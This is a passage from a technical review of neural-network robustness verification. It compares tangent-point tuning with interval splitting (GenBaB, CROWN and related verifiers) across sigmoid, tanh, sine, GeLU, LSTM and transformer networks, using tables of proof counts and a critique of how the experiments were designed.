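Fixed lines left 395 images that might still be provable. Tuning the tangent points proved 182 of them (46%), splitting intervals proved another 32 (8%), and the rest remained open.

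More than half of tuning's gain came from the tanh 6×100 and 6×200 networks, partly because CROWN's fixed lines did badly there. DeepPoly, a 2019 verifier that chooses its fixed lines by a different rule, verified 38 and 39 images on these networks, while CROWN verified 18 and 24. DeepPoly did worse than CROWN on the other six networks. Using the better of the two rules on each network would have verified 406 images in total, reducing tuning's gain to 147.

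Tuned lines also verified more images than PRIMA on every network, 553 against 444 in total. PRIMA's joint relaxation evidently did not make up for its other weaknesses, which may include wider pre-activation intervals.

Splitting added nothing on the sigmoid 9×100 and tanh 6×100 networks, although about 30 images remained open on each. Shi and colleagues suggest that the bounds on these images were too loose before the first split, possibly because the networks were not trained for robustness. This is plausible, because raising a bound from far below zero takes many levels of splits. But they do not report the bounds, and other networks from the same earlier studies gained up to nine proofs. Depth may also matter, since the two nine-layer networks gained only one proof between them.

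### Sigmoid and tanh networks for CIFAR-10

On six CIFAR-10 networks, tuning tangent points verified 157 of 600 hard images, and adding interval splitting raised the count to 255. The table also breaks down the gain from splitting by how the verifier chose its cuts. The first method adapts BaBSR, an older score for ReLU networks, and always cuts at the midpoint. The second replaces BaBSR with GenBaB's own neuron score, and the third also uses precomputed cut points.

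| Network | Tuned lines | Splits, simple rule | Splits, GenBaB score | Splits, GenBaB score and cut table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid 4×100 | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Sigmoid 4×500 | 16 | 19 | 24 | 24 |
| Sigmoid 6×100 | 43 | 44 | 63 | 64 |
| Sigmoid 6×200 | 39 | 41 | 49 | 50 |
| Tanh 4×100 | 25 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| Tanh 6×100 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Total of 600 | 157 | 180 | 251 | 255 |

For every proof that splitting added, tuning added about six on MNIST but only 1.6 on CIFAR-10. Both ratios count only images that fixed lines failed to prove, so the filter does not explain the difference. The CIFAR-10 networks differ from the MNIST ones in training, depth, data and the size of ε, and the experiments do not show which matters most. Adversarial training is a good candidate, since it was meant to make the networks easier to verify.

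The gain from splitting depends heavily on which neurons are split. On the sigmoid 4×100 network, tuning alone proved 28 images, splitting with a simple rule for choosing neurons proved 34, and the full method proved 58. Over all six networks, the simple rule added 23 proofs, the better score another 71 and the cut table only 4. Tests of the simple rule alone would have suggested that splitting adds little to tuning. GenBaB's result may likewise understate the gain from splitting, because an even better score might settle some of the 345 images still open.

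For ReLU, the choice between these two scores matters much less. On a convolutional ReLU network, Shi and colleagues verified 45.6% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with BaBSR and 46.0% with their own score. Adding another score designed for ReLU raised both to 46.2%.

Splitting helps less on wider networks. It verified 30 more images on the sigmoid 4×100 network and 8 more on the 4×500 network. In a wide layer each neuron usually contributes a smaller share of the total error, so one split removes less of it, and both networks had the same time limit. These gains are also uncertain, because the samples are small and Shi and colleagues report only one trained network for each architecture. If 8 of 100 images gain from splitting, the share among all similar images could plausibly be about 4% to 15%.

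### Sine and GeLU

Splitting mattered most for the sine. Tuned lines proved 10 of 300 hard images on three networks, and splits raised the count to 117.

| Network | Tuned lines | Splits, simple rule | Splits, GenBaB score | Splits, GenBaB score and cut table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine 4×100 | 4 | 9 | 56 | 60 |
| Sine 4×200 | 2 | 8 | 34 | 35 |
| Sine 4×500 | 4 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
| GeLU 4×100 | 44 | 64 | 74 | 82 |
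| GeLU 4×200 | 33 | 54 | 59 | 65 |
| GeLU 4×500 | 27 | 39 | 36 | 39 |

Shi and colleagues note that the gain from splitting is larger for functions with stronger nonlinearity. On [−3π/2, 3π/2], for example, the sine reaches 1 at −3π/2 and π/2, and −1 at −π/2 and 3π/2. Between −π/2 and π/2, its upper envelope is therefore the constant 1 and its lower envelope the constant −1, and tuning the tangent points cannot reduce the gap of 2. Cuts at −π/2 and π/2 leave three S-shaped pieces, each with a largest gap of 0.28. For tanh on [−2, 2], a cut at zero removes less than a third of the gap. Splitting can have a large advantage even if only a few sine neurons have intervals as wide as 3π.

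On the GeLU networks, tuning gave 104 proofs, simple splitting 157, and the full method 186, so simple splitting gave most of the improvement. This is not surprising, since BaBSR was designed for ReLU, which GeLU resembles. The cut table helped more here than on the other networks, adding 17 proofs in total. GeLU bends mostly near zero, and a midpoint cut on a lopsided interval can miss the bend. On the widest GeLU network, the new score led to three fewer proofs than the simple rule, and adding the cut table made up the difference.

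Among GeLU networks, splitting helped most on a ResNet, a convolutional network with shortcut connections between layers. Shi and colleagues trained this one, which had two residual blocks, with ε = 2/255. Tuning the tangent points verified 24 images, and adding splitting raised the count to 74, so the benefit of splitting is not limited to small fully connected networks.

They also repeated the experiment with larger perturbations on 4×100 networks. Each entry gives the count with tuned lines, then the count with splits.

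| Activation | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 28 → 58 | 33 → 56 | 16 → 37 |
| Tanh | 25 → 49 | 15 → 26 | 11 → 19 |
| Sine | 4 → 60 | 11 → 65 | 2 → 22 |
| GeLU | 44 → 82 | 39 → 65 | 34 → 35 |

Splitting still helped at every ε, although it proved only one more GeLU image at 8/255. Comparisons between ε values are unreliable because the networks, the filtered images or both must have changed. Tuned lines proved more sigmoid images at 2/255 than at 1/255, which is impossible for the same network and images, since a proof for the larger box also covers the smaller one.

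### LSTMs, attention and vision transformers

Splitting helped little on LSTMs. The MNIST network processes each image in seven slices, and the CIFAR-10 networks process each image in four. Each network has 32 or 64 hidden neurons.

| LSTM | Tuned lines | Tuned lines and splits | Limit from the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 32 neurons | 82 | 84 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 neurons | 16 | 20 | 100 |
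| CIFAR-10, 64 neurons | 9 | 14 | 100 |

Tuning alone proved more images than PROVER, a verifier specialized for recurrent networks, which proved 63, 8 and 3. The remaining gap on CIFAR-10 is wide, perhaps because splitting one factor's interval only halves the largest error of a product.

Splitting raised the number of proofs, out of 500, from 444 to 450, from 388 to 455 and from 176 to 232 on the three single-layer attention networks for MNIST. The last count exceeds the 206 proofs obtained with the softmax bounds of Wei and others.

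The gain is much larger on vision transformers, but almost none of it comes from splitting the smooth functions. These networks contain ReLUs as well as products, divisions, squares, square roots and exponentials. Shi and colleagues therefore added a run that splits only the ReLU neurons.

| Network | Tuned lines | ReLU splits only | All splits | Limit from the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 3 attention heads | 1 | 47 | 49 | 67 |
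| 1 layer, 6 attention heads | 3 | 70 | 72 | 92 |
| 2 layers, 3 attention heads | 11 | 63 | 65 | 72 |
| 2 layers, 6 attention heads | 7 | 55 | 56 | 69 |
| Total | 22 | 235 | 242 | 300 |

Of the 220 proofs that splitting added, 213 needed only ReLU splits, which α,β-CROWN could already make before GenBaB. Splitting the other functions added the remaining seven. The main results table compares against "no splitting", so the comparison greatly overstates what GenBaB's new kinds of split contributed on these networks.

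Results on the power-flow benchmark were similar, on a smaller scale. An attack disproved one of its 23 properties, and tuned lines proved 16 of the other 22. Splitting ReLUs with GenBaB's score raised this to 21, and splitting all functions raised it to 22. Splitting ReLUs with α,β-CROWN's usual ReLU score proved only 18, so the choice of which neuron to split again mattered more than which kinds of function were split.

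### The missing run: splits without tuning

The experiments measure what tuning the tangent points adds to a verifier that doesn't split intervals, and what splitting adds to one that already tunes. These gains can overlap, so the gain credited to each technique depends on which is added first. A full comparison would need a fourth run that splits intervals but keeps the tangent points fixed.

In the earlier one-neuron example, a tuned line proves tanh(x) − 0.5x + 0.3 > 0 on [−2, 2] and the fixed rules do not. Cutting the interval into eight equal pieces with midpoint tangents also proves it, since the tangent's error on each piece is at most 0.024, which is less than the margin of 0.034. GenBaB's results would count such a property towards tuning only because tuning comes before splitting.

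Shi and colleagues ran one verifier, VeriNet, that splits intervals without tuning tangent points. The table gives VeriNet's total number of proofs across the six fully connected MNIST networks.

| Verifier | Lines | Splits | Three sigmoid networks | Three tanh networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN | fixed | no | 165 | 86 |
| VeriNet | fixed | yes | 202 | 77 |
| α,β-CROWN | tuned | no | 205 | 195 |
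| GenBaB | tuned | yes | 216 | 202 |

On the sigmoid networks, splitting with fixed lines did about as well as tuning the lines without splitting. On the tanh networks, VeriNet verified fewer images than plain CROWN, which does not split. VeriNet differs from CROWN in its fixed lines, its solver and its rule for choosing splits, so these figures cannot isolate the effect of any one of them. They suggest that splitting with badly chosen lines can exceed the time limit.

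Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, come closer to the missing experiment. They start from POPQORN, which extends bound propagation to recurrent networks, and do not describe tuning its lines to improve the final bound. If the bound is too low, they rank the hidden neurons whose intervals contain zero by their influence on the correct label's score. They split the top five one at a time, making up to 31 splits. After each split they recompute the intervals at all later time steps, which GenBaB does not do. Like GenBaB, they split tanh neurons at zero and LSTM gates at the least-area point.

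The experiments used 50 images or pen strokes per network, with ε raised in steps of 0.001 until the unsplit verifier failed. An input counted as recovered if the verifier proved it with splitting at that ε. The table shows the total recovered for tanh networks with 16, 32 and 64 hidden neurons on CIFAR-10, and for LSTMs with 4 to 32 hidden neurons on MNIST.

| Network | Time steps | Inputs that needed splits | Recovered by splits |
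|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 150 | 93 |
| Tanh, CIFAR-10 | 12 | 150 | 76 |
| Tanh, CIFAR-10 | 24 | 150 | 45 |
| Tanh, CIFAR-10 | 32 | 150 | 30 |
| LSTM, MNIST | 1 | 127 | 70 |
| LSTM, MNIST | 2 | 176 | 112 |
| LSTM, MNIST | 4 | 200 | 89 |
| LSTM, MNIST | 7 | 200 | 42 |

Splitting without tuning therefore does help, but the test is easier than GenBaB's, because an input counts as recovered as soon as splitting extends the proved ε by one step of 0.001. GenBaB had to close the whole gap at a fixed ε. Lin and Hong do not report gains in certified radius, so their results cannot be compared with Fastened CROWN's either.

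Lin and Hong explain that the recovery rate falls as the sequence grows because a fixed number of splits removes a smaller share of the error that accumulates over time. This explanation also fits GenBaB's gain of only two proofs on the seven-step LSTM. Lin and Hong warn that the ranking of neurons depends on random samples, that they tested only the first 50 inputs, and that other trained copies of the same network could give different results. The verifier took longer with splits than without them in every configuration.

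*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* reports the converse experiment, in which splitting was always on and only the first relaxation changed. The solver was Marabou, with a limit of 235 minutes per query. On a network with leaky ReLU (a ReLU with a small slope below zero) and sigmoid activations, it solved 18 of 36 queries when it started from DeepPoly's fixed lines. Adding joint constraints on a few neurons raised this to 27. Solved queries took an average of 19 seconds without the joint constraints and 22 seconds with them.

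The better starting relaxation settled nine queries that splitting had not settled in almost four hours. This supports tightening the relaxation first, although the improvement came from joint constraints rather than tuned tangent points. The sample is narrow, since all 36 queries concern one MNIST image at four values of ε. The count of settled queries also includes any that the solver settled by finding a counterexample. Adding joint constraints for nearly all the neurons brought the count back down to 18, so a tighter relaxation does not always lead to more proofs.

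### Unequal time

The runs also used different amounts of time. GenBaB can use the full 300 seconds, while α,β-CROWN without splits stops when its tuning ends and, as Shi and colleagues point out, cannot use the time it has left. They plot the number of proofs against running time, and GenBaB's count keeps rising as the time limit grows. They argue that average running time would be misleading too, since a stronger verifier also solves harder problems, which take longer.

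A fairer baseline would spend the remaining time on more gradient steps, different learning rates or new starting points. Nobody has reported such a run on these networks. König and colleagues' search over two shared numbers gives a rough idea of what extra tuning might achieve. That search raised the share of images proved on other networks by half a percentage point, whereas splitting added 16 points on the six CIFAR-10 networks. Extra tuning would therefore probably narrow the gap without closing it, and the ceiling on single-neuron relaxations limits its gains in any case.

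The hardware affects the splitting figures more than the tangent-point figures. The GTX 1080 Ti dates from 2017, and a newer GPU would bound more subdomains in 300 seconds. If every path needs the same number of splits, a GPU ten times faster would allow only about three more levels of splitting, because each level doubles the number of subdomains. Faster hardware would therefore help most on images that GenBaB had nearly proved.

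### A result that an attack contradicts

The largest reported gain from splitting on a sigmoid network is probably wrong. It comes from *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Haoze Wu and others, 2022), which extended Marabou to sigmoid networks and tested refinement on top of PRIMA. On the sigmoid 9×100 network for MNIST, PRIMA alone proved 57 images robust, and PRIMA with refinement proved 96. Each job had 16 processor threads and a 30-minute limit.

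An attack by Shi and colleagues left only 92 images that could be robust on that network, so at least four of the 96 proofs must be false if both groups tested the same problem. They very likely did, because the network and ε match, and PRIMA's count of 57 is close to the 56 that Müller and colleagues had reported. Shi and colleagues put a question mark beside the 96 and cite a later study of verifier soundness that also reported the discrepancy.

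The method may still be sound. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* states that two straight segments on one neuron are always enough to exclude a given spurious counterexample, whichever sound relaxation the verifier started from. A bug, a rounding error or a difference in how the two groups prepared the images could each explain the 96.

On the other three sigmoid networks, Marabou verified 65, 75 and 63 images, 203 in total. On the same networks, tuning the lines without splitting verified 227, and GenBaB verified 246. The suspect gain of 39 images on a single network is larger than the total of 32 that GenBaB's splits added across all eight MNIST networks, so including it would greatly change any estimate of how much splitting adds.
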